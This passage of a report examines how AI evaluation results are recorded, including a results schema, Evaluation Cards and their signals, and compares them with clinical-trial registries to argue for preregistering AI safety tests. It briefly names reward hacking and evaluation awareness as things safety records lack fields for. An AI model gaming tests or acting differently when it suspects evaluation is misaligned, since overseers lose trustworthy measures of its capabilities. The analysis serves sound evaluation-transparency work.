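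Each record is a JSON file, which is plain text made up of labelled values. Version 0.2.2 of the format, or schema, has these main parts:

| Part | Required? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Yes | Who reported the result, and their relationship to the model's developer |
| Evaluation software | Yes | Name and version |
| Model | Yes | Developer and model name; optionally, the service that ran it |
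| Result | Yes | The test, the metric, whether higher is better, and the score; optionally, its uncertainty |
| Settings | No | Temperature (which controls randomness), token limits, prompt template, tools |
| Item-level file | No | Each question, the model's answer and its mark |

A record must include its creation date, but the test date is optional. Batzner and colleagues kept the required fields to a minimum so that the database could include older results with missing details. A record is therefore valid even if it lists no settings.

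The item-level file can hold the full transcript of an agent's work, including its tool calls, token use and errors. It can also include a hash for each question, a short code computed from the question and its answer key. Software can use these hashes to match identically worded questions that two developers have numbered differently, which allows two models to be compared question by question. OpenEval, a separate archive of item-level results, holds more than 8 million model responses from 64 benchmarks.

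Before a record enters the database, a validator checks that the required fields are present and contain the right type of value, and warns about likely duplicates. It cannot verify that a score is correct. Maintainers don't overwrite a record to correct it. The correction is a new record, and the old one stays with a note that points to the new one. If two valid results conflict, both stay in the database.

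Converters create records automatically from the output of three widely used evaluation programs. One is Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running tests. An Inspect log contains the task, dataset, model, software versions and settings, the steps the scaffold followed, the scores, and a trace of every sample. Inspect writes the log itself, so nobody has to fill in a form afterwards. The converter can also recover details that the tester left out. If a log names the model only as "gpt-4o-mini", for example, the converter may find the exact version, dated 18 July 2024, in the data returned with the model's answers.

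### How far scores for the same test diverge

Two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the evaluation software. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that gaps of up to 20 points between nominally identical tests are not uncommon.

Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 tests on three older open models and compared each answer with the official record. Most scores agreed, but two tests had serious problems. On one, the rerun had drawn different questions from the official run, although both used the same recipe. On the other, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score above zero. A reader who saw only the two averages might have put the gap down to chance. If a dangerous-capability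 test failed in the same way, the model would look safe because it had not answered.

The database also makes it easier to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold. On the hard version of CORE-Bench, it has results for two Claude models in two scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The newer model is about 9 points worse in one scaffold and 36 points better in the other. Readers can see this only if the records include the scaffold, and many records lack much simpler details. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results included a temperature and 23% included a maximum number of tokens.

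### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards combine these records with information about the tests and the models. Each score has a place in a hierarchy of five levels. "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH", for example, becomes:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related tests | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several tests together | Artificial Analysis |
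| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of a benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Such a hierarchy could give the single-answer and multiple-response forms of the Virology Capabilities Test separate paths, so that software would not compare a model's score on one form with the experts' score on the other.

The cards also carry four signals, which software computes from the records. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives the current definitions:

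| Signal | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record discloses each of eight items that applies: decoding (settings such as temperature), reasoning budget, output length, evaluation software, its version, context handling, test set and number of attempts |
| Completeness | The average share of 28 documentation fields that somebody has filled in |
| Provenance | Whether the developer, an outsider or both together produced the score, and whether anyone else has reported one |
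| Comparability | Whether reports of the same model on the same test differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to 101,955 existing results in 2026 and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. Of the 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5% limit.

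By November 2026, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* put the share of results with an undisclosed setup item at 78%. Comparing this with June's 96.5% does not show whether developers report more than they did, because the Coalition changed the definition in between and the collection grew. In June, a result had to include both a temperature and a maximum number of tokens. Now any one of several decoding settings is enough, and the list includes new items.

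### Two records for one hacking test

Suppose that the invented developers A and B each submit a record of the hacking test on which both scored 40%. These versions use simplified field names and leave out dates and record numbers. Developer A's record is:

```json
{
  "model": "developer-a/model-a",
  "evaluator_relationship": "first_party",
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3"},
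  "evaluation_name": "network-hacking",
  "metric": "pass@1",
  "score": 0.40,
  "n_samples": 100,
  "temperature": 1.0,
  "token_limit": 2000000,
  "max_attempts": 1,
  "scaffold": "command line"
}
```

Developer B's is shorter:

```json
{
  "model": "developer-b/model-b",
  "evaluator_relationship": "first_party",
  "eval_library": {"name": "custom", "version": "1.0"},
  "evaluation_name": "network-hacking",
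  "metric": "accuracy",
  "score": 0.40,
  "n_samples": 80,
  "temperature": 1.0,
  "token_limit": 2000000
}
```

An analyst could write a short program to compare the two records field by field. It would catch some of the differences between the tests:

| Difference | Would the program flag it? |
|---|---|
| A ran 100 tasks and B ran 80 | Yes |
| A counted its only attempt; B counted any success in ten | Partly: the metrics have different names, and B's number of attempts is missing |
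| B gave the model hacking tools, notes and retries | Partly: B's scaffold is missing |
| B's token limit applied to each attempt, so ten attempts could use 20 million tokens | No: both records contain the same number |
| B tested a version from six weeks before release | No: the model's name is the same |
| B spent two weeks improving its prompts | No: neither record mentions this |
| A left its safeguards on and B turned them off | No: neither record mentions this |

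The signals on Evaluation Cards would be less useful here than the analyst's program. The comparability signal compares several reports on the same model, so it would flag nothing here because A and B tested different models.

The reproducibility signal would favour the wrong developer. A's record names a scaffold, so the software treats the run as agentic and checks for a description of how the scaffold handled long conversations. A did not record this, so its result gets a flag. Nothing in B's record indicates an agentic run, so the software does not check for details about long conversations or the number of attempts. B has disclosed everything else that applies, so its result gets no flag. The rule has a sensible purpose, since without it every multiple-choice test would get a flag for lacking agent settings. But the Coalition could fix the problem by marking the test itself as agentic,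 so that the same items apply to everyone who runs it.

Item-level files would help much more. Suppose both developers attach them, and B's file includes all ten attempts. Software could match the 80 tasks that both developers ran and count only first attempts. It might show that A's model solved 34 of them (42.5%) and B's solved 6 (7.5%). That is a gap of 35 percentage points between models with identical headline scores, although the differences in safeguards, prompts and scaffold would remain.

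### What safety tests need that the schema lacks

Version 0.2.2 was still the version under discussion in July 2026, when EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* listed 79 open comments on it. Its fields suit ordinary benchmarks better than safety tests:

| Information | In version 0.2.2 | What a safety record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | No field, though item-level files can log refusals as errors | Which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused |
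| Elicitation effort | No field; the prompt and settings are optional | Number of prompts compared, staff hours, any fine-tuning |
| Budget | Optional | Limits for each attempt and in total |
| Model version | The name is required, but it need not identify a version | The exact version, and how it differs from the released one |
| Danger threshold | No field | The warning score set in advance, and the level in the safety framework |
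| Human baseline | Optional, and only among the settings for model graders | The score, and who the people were |
| Reward hacking and evaluation awareness | No field | Number of affected runs, and how they counted towards the score |
| Redaction | No field | What the developer withheld, why, and who has seen it |

Developers could put all of this in a section called `additional_details`, which accepts any label. Drupal's *[Layer 2] Cross-project result envelope tracking* describes an open-source web project that did this because the schema does not allow new top-level fields. This works within a single project. But if one developer writes "safeguards: off" and another writes "helpful-only model: yes", software cannot match the two labels, even though they may mean the same thing. Developers of the most capable models would have to agree on a shared list of labels, which they could do without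 waiting for a new version of the schema.

The reason for a redaction matters because an empty field is ambiguous. If the token limit is missing, the testers may not have recorded it, the developer may have withheld it, or the test may have had none. The EvalEval Coalition's reviewers have not settled whether "unknown" suits every kind of missing value. According to the Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, Evaluation Cards treat any undisclosed detail as a claim that the developer chose not to make. That is fair for a missing temperature setting, but less fair for a prompt that would help someone build a weapon. A code for "withheld for security", with a link to a statement from an outside body that has seen the prompt, would let readers distinguish developers who withheld a prompt out of caution from those who carelessly left it out.

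Item-level files raise a similar difficulty because the schema requires the text of each question, which a developer will not publish for a test of bioweapons knowledge. If the schema also accepted a hash in place of the text, two developers could show that they had used the same questions and compare their results question by question, while keeping the questions private.

### Empty fields and false precision

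Frontier developers have so far contributed little to the database. By Batzner and colleagues' count, 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and 12% from Hugging Face. Google DeepMind was the source of 108 results, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed as a source. Their models are in the database because other people copied scores from papers and leaderboards, and a copied score can include only the settings published with it.

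In November, the Coalition counted 8% of results as coming from the model's own developer. This share is uncertain because contributors have labelled the source inconsistently. For instance, when a website copies a developer's score, some contributors may label it as an outsider's measurement.

EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that a Hugging Face result file needs only a dataset, a task and a value for a score to appear on a model's page. A date, notes and a link to the full record are optional. A badge shows whether the score came from the model's author, came from the community or was independently verified. A separate file on the benchmark's page, in Inspect's format, describes how to run the test, so readers can at least see the standard conditions.

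These files are poorly suited to comparing the most dangerous models. The Coalition's tool for creating them covers four benchmarks of general knowledge, science and mathematics, and none of dangerous abilities. A score also requires a model page on Hugging Face, which companies usually don't create for models that run only on their own servers. Where a page exists, the model's author can hide results on it.

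A developer that already keeps detailed logs could convert them with little work, and would mostly have to decide what to release, so effort is probably not the main obstacle. But a developer that fills in every field gives critics more to examine than a rival that leaves them blank. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* tries to counter this by giving every model in the collection a badge, whether or not its developer took part. The badge shows the share of the model's results with a documented setup, such as "36%, 14 / 39 reported". A version of the schema for safety tests could require the fields that the general version leaves optional. This would exclude many older results, but those are seldom useful for comparing dangerous abilities.

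Neat numbers on a public page can also suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. The 5% threshold for flagging diverging scores is the same for every test, however many questions it has. On a 33-question test, two more correct answers raise the score by 6 points and trigger the flag, although this could easily be chance. On a 10,000-question test, a gap of 4 points is very unlikely to be chance but is not flagged. Reuel and colleagues list this as a limitation. A rule based on each result's standard error would be better, but many records do not include the number of questions.

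Averages can mislead in the same way. EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* explains that when a model has several results on one benchmark, the summary page shows their median. If GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% were its only results on ARC-AGI-3, the page would show 81.3%, a score the model got in neither scaffold. The more detailed view for researchers gives the range and each source's settings, and anyone using the database to judge a dangerous ability should start there.

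## What clinical trial registries achieved

A database can hold only results that somebody chose to publish. Medical researchers faced this problem with clinical trials, which test treatments on people. The companies and universities that run trials, known as sponsors, could leave a disappointing one unpublished, or publish it with a different main result. Public registries make both harder, because sponsors have to describe a trial before anyone knows the results. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, so researchers have had time to measure what it changed.

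### How unfavourable trials disappeared

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it will use to support its application. It sets out its methods in advance and must later report the results it got with them. The FDA therefore had a full record of antidepressant trials, while doctors saw mostly those published in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's record with the published one for 74 trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients.

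| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published papers covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

The 22 unpublished trials illustrate publication bias, in which a study's result affects whether it gets published. The 11 in the next column illustrate outcome switching. Researchers choose a primary outcome in advance as the main test of a treatment. In these 11 trials, the drug did not do significantly better than placebo on that outcome, and the authors presented a more favourable one as if it had been the primary outcome. Nine of the papers omitted the original outcome altogether.

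Turner and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate how much each practice contributed. Turner's team expressed each drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation.

| Data used | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| FDA's figures, all 74 trials | 0.31 |
| FDA's figures, published trials only | 0.37 |
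| Journals' figures, published trials only | 0.41 |

Roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from the missing trials and 0.04 from how authors reported the others. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, but by about a quarter less than in the journals.

Outcome switching can make a useless drug look effective. If the drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and researchers take ten independent measures and report the best, the chance that at least one looks good is about 40%. The same arithmetic applies to a model's ten attempts at a task. Measures in a real trial overlap, which lowers the chance, but it stays well above 5%.

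Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the trials or journal editors had rejected them. A public registry helps in both cases, since posting an entry doesn't require an editor's consent. The FDA's own record was much less useful to doctors. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team had to get paper copies of the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

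### What a registry entry fixes in advance

Suppose a company plans to test an antidepressant on 300 people. Before enrolling anyone, it files a public entry in a registry, which gives the trial a permanent number. Outsiders then know the trial exists, whatever happens to it. The entry also includes the design, the eligibility criteria and the primary outcome, which is the change in patients' scores on a particular depression scale after eight weeks.

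A company might find that its drug does better than placebo at week four but not at week eight. If it publishes the week-four result as its main finding, a reader can look up the trial's number in the registry and see that the company had planned a different primary outcome. The registry also keeps earlier versions of each entry with their dates, so if the company edited the entry before publishing, a reader could see that it had changed the primary outcome after the last patient's final visit.

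The company might also publish nothing, so it has a deadline for posting a summary of the results in the registry itself. In the United States, the deadline is generally one year after researchers finish collecting data on the primary outcome.

These parts depend on one another. Without a registration number, a reader may not be able to match a paper to its entry, especially when a company has run several similar trials of one drug. Without a dated history, the sponsor could rewrite the plan to fit the data. Without a deadline for results, a doctor could learn from the registry that a trial had taken place, but not whether the drug had worked.

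### From a journal's condition to a legal duty

A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which sets common rules for medical journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the sponsor had registered it in advance. The rule took effect the next year. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the 2008 study, reports that registrations rose by 73% in five months.

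The editors had no legal power over sponsors, but they controlled publication in journals where researchers badly wanted to appear. There is some evidence that their registration rule also made papers more accurate. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* compared registry entries with the papers that followed. The primary outcomes disagreed in 13 of 38 trials (34%) in journals that required registration, and in 19 of 33 (58%) in journals that did not. The difference is barely statistically significant, and journals with strict rules may simply attract more careful authors.

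Journals could do nothing about a trial that nobody submitted to them. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 therefore required sponsors to register certain trials and post their results, even if they never wrote a paper. But the detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017, and Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, an independent tracker at the University of Oxford, treats the law as effectively in force only for trials due after January 2018. The FDA set out its procedure for fines in August 2020, as Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) reported. The agency sent its first formal notice to a sponsor in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law.

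The law also exempts most studies in the registry, including observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and phase 1 trials, which are small early studies of a new drug. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* counts more than 500,000 registered studies as of July 2024.

### Why a reporting checklist does a different job

The CONSORT guidelines, which McCaslin and colleagues took as a precedent for their standard on model reports, date from 1996 and were revised in 2001. They list what a paper on a randomised trial should contain, such as a diagram that accounts for every participant from enrolment to the final analysis. Authors follow them after the trial, when they already know the results.

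A registry entry contains much less detail, but it exists before the results do. In the antidepressant example, the company could follow a checklist closely and still present week four as its main result. It could describe the scale, the patients and the statistics in full, and a reader who had only the paper would see nothing wrong. CONSORT also has no effect on a trial that nobody writes up. But a registry entry contains little information about how well the sponsor carried out the trial, and readers learn that mainly from a detailed paper.

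### The fall in positive heart trials

The most striking figures on registration come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

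None of the earlier trials was registered before its results came out, while all of the later ones were. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been able to choose their main measure afterwards, about half of these trials could have looked successful, much as before 2000.

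Kaplan and Irvin tested other explanations for the fall. Researchers compared new treatments with a placebo about as often in the later trials (64%) as in the earlier ones (60%), so the fall was not due to tougher comparisons. Publication bias is also unlikely to explain it, since researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

But the comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Registration coincided exactly with the change of period, so its effect cannot be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The Institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones.

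The trials' start dates also make it harder to attribute the decline in positive results to registration. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry predated its paper, even if the trial was already under way when the sponsor filed the entry. According to their table, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when there was no public registry, and only one of those 18 showed a benefit. If committing to outcomes before enrolling the first patient were the main cause of the decline, the results of these 18 trials should have been closer to those of the older trials. An entry filed halfway through a trial could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, so registration may have contributed, but how much is unknown.

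### Other measurements before and after the rules

The 2022 follow-up on antidepressants is better evidence about reporting, because it again used the FDA's files to establish what each trial had found. Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered half of the trials positive, about the same share as for the older drugs, but the reporting of the other half had changed. Two more studies made similar comparisons. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covered 165 trials supporting approvals of high-risk heart devices, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period*, covered 12,240 cancer trials.

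| Trials | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Unfavourable trials that authors published as unfavourable | 11% | 47% |
| Heart devices | Trials in the registry | 50% | 98% |
| Heart devices | Trials with results in the registry | 15% | 84% |
| Cancer | Trials with results anywhere within 24 months | 5.1% | 39.1% |

All four measures improved greatly, though some started very low. The heart-device trials probably give too favourable a picture, because they all supported successful applications, and sponsors have less reason to report trials of products they have abandoned.

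For antidepressants, the exaggeration of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They think the new rules played a major part in this improvement, but note that antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and heavy bad publicity, which alone might explain it.

Of the 15 unfavourable trials on their list, eight have a registry number. All eight were published in a journal, though two of them in a misleading form. Six of the seven without a number were never published in one. Registration may not explain this difference, since the trials without a number may mostly be older, and a company that intends to hide a trial has reason not to register it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if registration makes a trial hard to hide but does little to ensure honest reporting.

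### Entries that nobody compares with the paper

A registry exposes outcome switching only if the entry is clear and somebody reads it. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* checked a random sample of 559 published trials against their registry entries.

| What the check found | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No registration | 4 | 0.7% |
| Registration only after the study was complete | 92 | 16.5% |
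| No clear primary outcome in the entry | 74 | 13.2% |
| A clear primary outcome, which the authors changed in the paper | 130 | 23.3% |
| A clear primary outcome, unchanged in the paper | 259 | 46.3% |

Almost every trial was registered, but the entry fully served its purpose for fewer than half of them. In a third of the 389 trials with a usable entry, the primary outcome changed between registration and publication. Most often, researchers left the registered outcome out of the paper or did not label it as primary.

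More recent figures are only a little better. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covered journals on digestive and liver disease, found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials (27%). In 32 of those, researchers measured the outcome at a different time from the one they had registered. Another 27 trials had outcomes too imprecise to compare.

Vague registry entries protect sponsors because almost any result will match them. If a sponsor registers only "improvement in depression" as the main outcome, it can later choose among, say, three rating scales, four dates and two ways of handling patients who dropped out. That makes 24 possible main results, and a reader could not say that any of them departed from the entry.

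The method for handling dropouts can by itself determine a trial's result, as two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine show. In the FDA's files, neither trial showed a significant benefit. The journal article pooled the two, handled dropouts with a method other than the planned one, and reported a significant benefit in the abstract. It did not present the disappointing results of the separate trials until the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials with the planned method, the benefit was not significant. Both trials had registry numbers, but an entry that named only the depression scale and the date would not have exposed the change of method.

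Journal editors are well placed to check papers against registry entries, because they can refuse to publish until the two agree. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether five leading journals did so, all of which had endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines. They checked new trials in these journals and sent the editors a correction letter for each misreported one. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the project's 67 trials left out 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. Goldacre and colleagues judged that 58 of the 67 needed a correction.

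These counts show that no one at the journals was reliably making the comparison, even though the editors had endorsed a checklist and a registration rule was in place. The counts include secondary outcomes, which matter less than primary ones, so they do not mean that 58 papers reached the wrong conclusion.

Even a careful comparison of outcomes would miss some distortions. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the antidepressant data to 105 trials. Authors published ten of the unfavourable trials as positive by dropping or switching outcomes. They reported another 15 as negative, but in five of the abstracts they still concluded that the treatment worked. Checking the primary outcome would not reveal the problem in those five, and a busy doctor may read only the abstract.

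### Deadlines without fines

Sponsors still often miss the deadline for reporting results. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. On 30 March it had sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) reports a lower share of missing results, 21.5%, from an independent tracker. TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results, blames much of the problem on the wording of the law. FDA staff have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it, so the number of violations is uncertain.

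University trials also have large gaps in registration and reporting. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Sponsors had registered 64% of them in advance and posted results in the registry for 46%. Within five years, 81% had some public result, including papers and conference abstracts. Many of these trials were small, and the law may not have applied to all of them, so the figures measure transparency more than legal compliance.

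The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, and up to another $10,000 for each day that a sponsor fails to correct them after a formal notice. A full year's delay could cost over $3.6 million, before adjustment for inflation. But FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists only eight formal notices from April 2021 to mid-2026 and no fines.

A case from 2026 shows how slowly the process moves. Duchesnay, a Canadian company, had tested a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. According to the FDA's letter of 17 March, the company began entering its results in the registry system and was still working on them in June 2022, but never completed the submission. The letter was a preliminary notice that gave Duchesnay 30 days before a further review. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent formal notices to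 Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October. These started another 30-day period, after which the FDA may seek a fine. Including these two, the FDA has sent about one formal notice for every 300 trials in its March mailing.

The few notices seem to work. UAEM, a campaign group that petitioned the FDA to impose fines, reports that they have been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. The FDA refused the request for fines, citing its discretion, but Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* notes that it agreed to publish its preliminary notices. Supporters of the March messages expect reminders to produce hundreds of missing results, because many sponsors are careless rather than secretive. Lawyers who advise sponsors told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that companies often don't know they must report results or forget the deadline.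 Reminders should help those companies, but they are less likely to persuade a company that is hiding a bad result and has seen that nobody is fined.

Europe has a newer law and similar trouble. Since 2022, sponsors of most drug trials in the European Union have had to post results within 12 months of the end of a trial, or within six if the patients are children. Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, describes a study of the first 234 trials to fall due:

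| Results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 116 | 50% |
| Late | 20 | 9% |
| Missing | 98 | 42% |

Some sponsors had met the deadline by filing incomplete reports. Bruckner's team found 47 documents in the registry that were filed as results but lacked the number of participants, the data for some primary outcomes, or both. Sponsors could upload any PDF, and no regulator checked its contents. The European Medicines Agency planned to require results as structured data, which would make incomplete reports easier to detect, but it had not set a date.

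In June, Health Action International (2026), TranspariMED and 18 other groups asked the board of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to take up the missing results. The EMA and national regulators replied jointly, pointing to a planned information campaign for sponsors that may reuse measures that had worked with an older European registry. National regulators can punish sponsors under the new law, and Bruckner's team intends to ask each regulator when it will use that power.

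Requiring AI developers to register their safety tests in advance would take a gatekeeper, and it is not obvious who that would be. Medical editors could reject an unregistered trial, and the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but an AI developer publishes its model report on its own website. It is also harder to verify that a developer registered a test before running it. A drug company needs months and hundreds of patients to get a trial's results, while an AI developer can run many tests in an afternoon and register a test after seeing the score.

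## Registering AI safety tests in advance, and what the law now requires

Hardly anyone who tests AI models publishes a plan first. Reuel and colleagues included a field in their Evaluation Cards for a link to a preregistration, which records a study's methods and main measures before data collection begins. The field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. When a developer gives its cut-off score and its result in the same document, a reader cannot tell whether the developer chose the cut-off before seeing the result.

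### What existing proposals would record

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that national governments keep registries of the most advanced models. A developer would have to enter each model before releasing it, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would describe the model's size, training compute, types of data and security. It would also cover the developer's own evaluations, with seven kinds of information:

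- the types of test
- the methods
- the scores
- results for individual questions, where possible
- the outcome of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- the risks found and the planned protections
- any gap between the model's behaviour and its intended goals

Most of the registered information would be confidential, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered. McKernon and colleagues decided against requiring particular tests until better ones exist. Officials would have several developers' results in one place. But developers would file results after testing, so if one ran ten tests and filed only the six most reassuring results, officials couldn't tell from the registry that the other four tests had been run.

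Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* includes a one-page proposal for an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", named after the American registry of clinical trials. Organisations would register and assess the psychological, ethical and societal effects of a new AI product before release. High-risk systems would have to meet thresholds set in advance. The proposal does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities.

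The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Under its definition, a team reviews and approves its experiments, and even drafts its reports of results, before setting up the model it will test. Drafting the report early makes the team decide what it would conclude from a high score and from a low one. But the definition doesn't require the team to show its plan to anyone outside the team.

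*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out the most detailed procedure, which has six phases. At the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, the team running the evaluation files a time-stamped plan. It can make the plan public or show it only to a review board or another trusted reader. In the last phase, the team publishes or files a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues wrote the procedure mainly for small and medium-sized teams, but they also criticise the largest developers, whose model reports give little information about whether the model took tests that the developer left out. They tried the procedure on five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so there is no evidence yet on whether it changes what developers publish.

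Support for preregistration is growing faster than its use. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute preregisters its own tests, and that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) treats the practice as a gold standard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments such as uplift studies, suggests that institutions could make preregistration mandatory as the field matures.

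### A registry entry for one hacking test

Suppose that the invented developer A is about to test a new model's hacking ability. Its entry might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model lineage | The final version from training run 7; if A releases a different version, it repeats the test on that one |
| Test version | Network-hacking test 2.1, all 100 tasks, none of them used for tuning |
| Primary measure | Share of tasks solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs |
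| Scoring | Detected reward hacking and refusals count as failures; A also reports the number of each |
| Scaffold | A's private scaffold, version 3; a public reference scaffold as a secondary measure |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Stopping rule | Tuning ends on 1 March, then five full runs; A repeats a run only if more than five tasks crash |
| Cut-off score | At 45% or more, A treats the model as having reached its capability threshold |
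| Due date | The day of release or 1 June, whichever comes first |

Unlike a drug company, which usually hopes for a high result, a developer has some reason to hope for a low one. Suppose that A's model has an even chance of solving each task, so that its true score is 50%, above the 45% cut-off. A single run of 100 tasks would still score below the cut-off about 14% of the time. If A made five runs and published only the lowest score, it would be below the cut-off about 52% of the time. The registered average of five runs would be below it only about 1% of the time.

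A reader who had the entry could catch some selective practices but not others:

| What A does | What the reader could find |
|---|---|
| Publishes only the lowest of the five runs | A registered the average |
| Scores 47%, then moves the cut-off to 50% | The dated cut-off was 45% |
| Scores 47%, then repeats the test with 10 million tokens and publishes that | A registered 50 million |
| Tests an early version and releases a stronger one | A registered the final version |
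| Gets a worrying score and publishes nothing | The due date has passed with no result |
| Makes three sets of five runs and publishes the lowest set | Nothing |
| Runs the test first, then files an entry that suits the score | Nothing |

The last two are the main weakness, since AI tests are quick to repeat. A registry could require the complete logs of every run, but A could leave out a log as easily as a score. Someone other than A would have to hold the logs or control access to the model.

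Registration also would not make A's result comparable with developer B's. If B registered its own test, budget and cut-off, both results would be honestly reported but would measure different things. Readers would at least know this before either score came out, when a regulator could still ask for one matching run.

### Two registered studies

A dated record can show how soon testing followed the plan and what was corrected, as in a small study, *norregel* (2026), which tests whether models know numerical values in Norwegian law and when they applied. Its author published the plan at 16:18 on 16 October 2026, 27 minutes before the main runs began. An audit of an earlier version had found an item with a wrong answer key and an exclusion rule that existed only as a recommendation, and the author corrected both in an addendum to the plan.

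The plan also required the author to publish the list of models before any result. The author saved the list on a local computer ten seconds before the first logged attempt to run the test, but published it the next day, after finishing the analysis. The study lists this as a deviation. The delay may have been harmless, because no result was public by then, but the author's own records are the only evidence that nobody dropped a model after seeing its score.

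*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) registered three predictions about how AI papers describe their tests. One was that model reports would state the elicitation budget more often than benchmark papers do. They stated it 21 percentage points less often, although this estimate rests on only four groups of model reports. The data supported only one prediction, that fewer than a quarter of documents of any type would state the budget. Without the registered plan, readers would not know that the result for model reports was the opposite of the prediction.

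### Sealing an entry and proving its date

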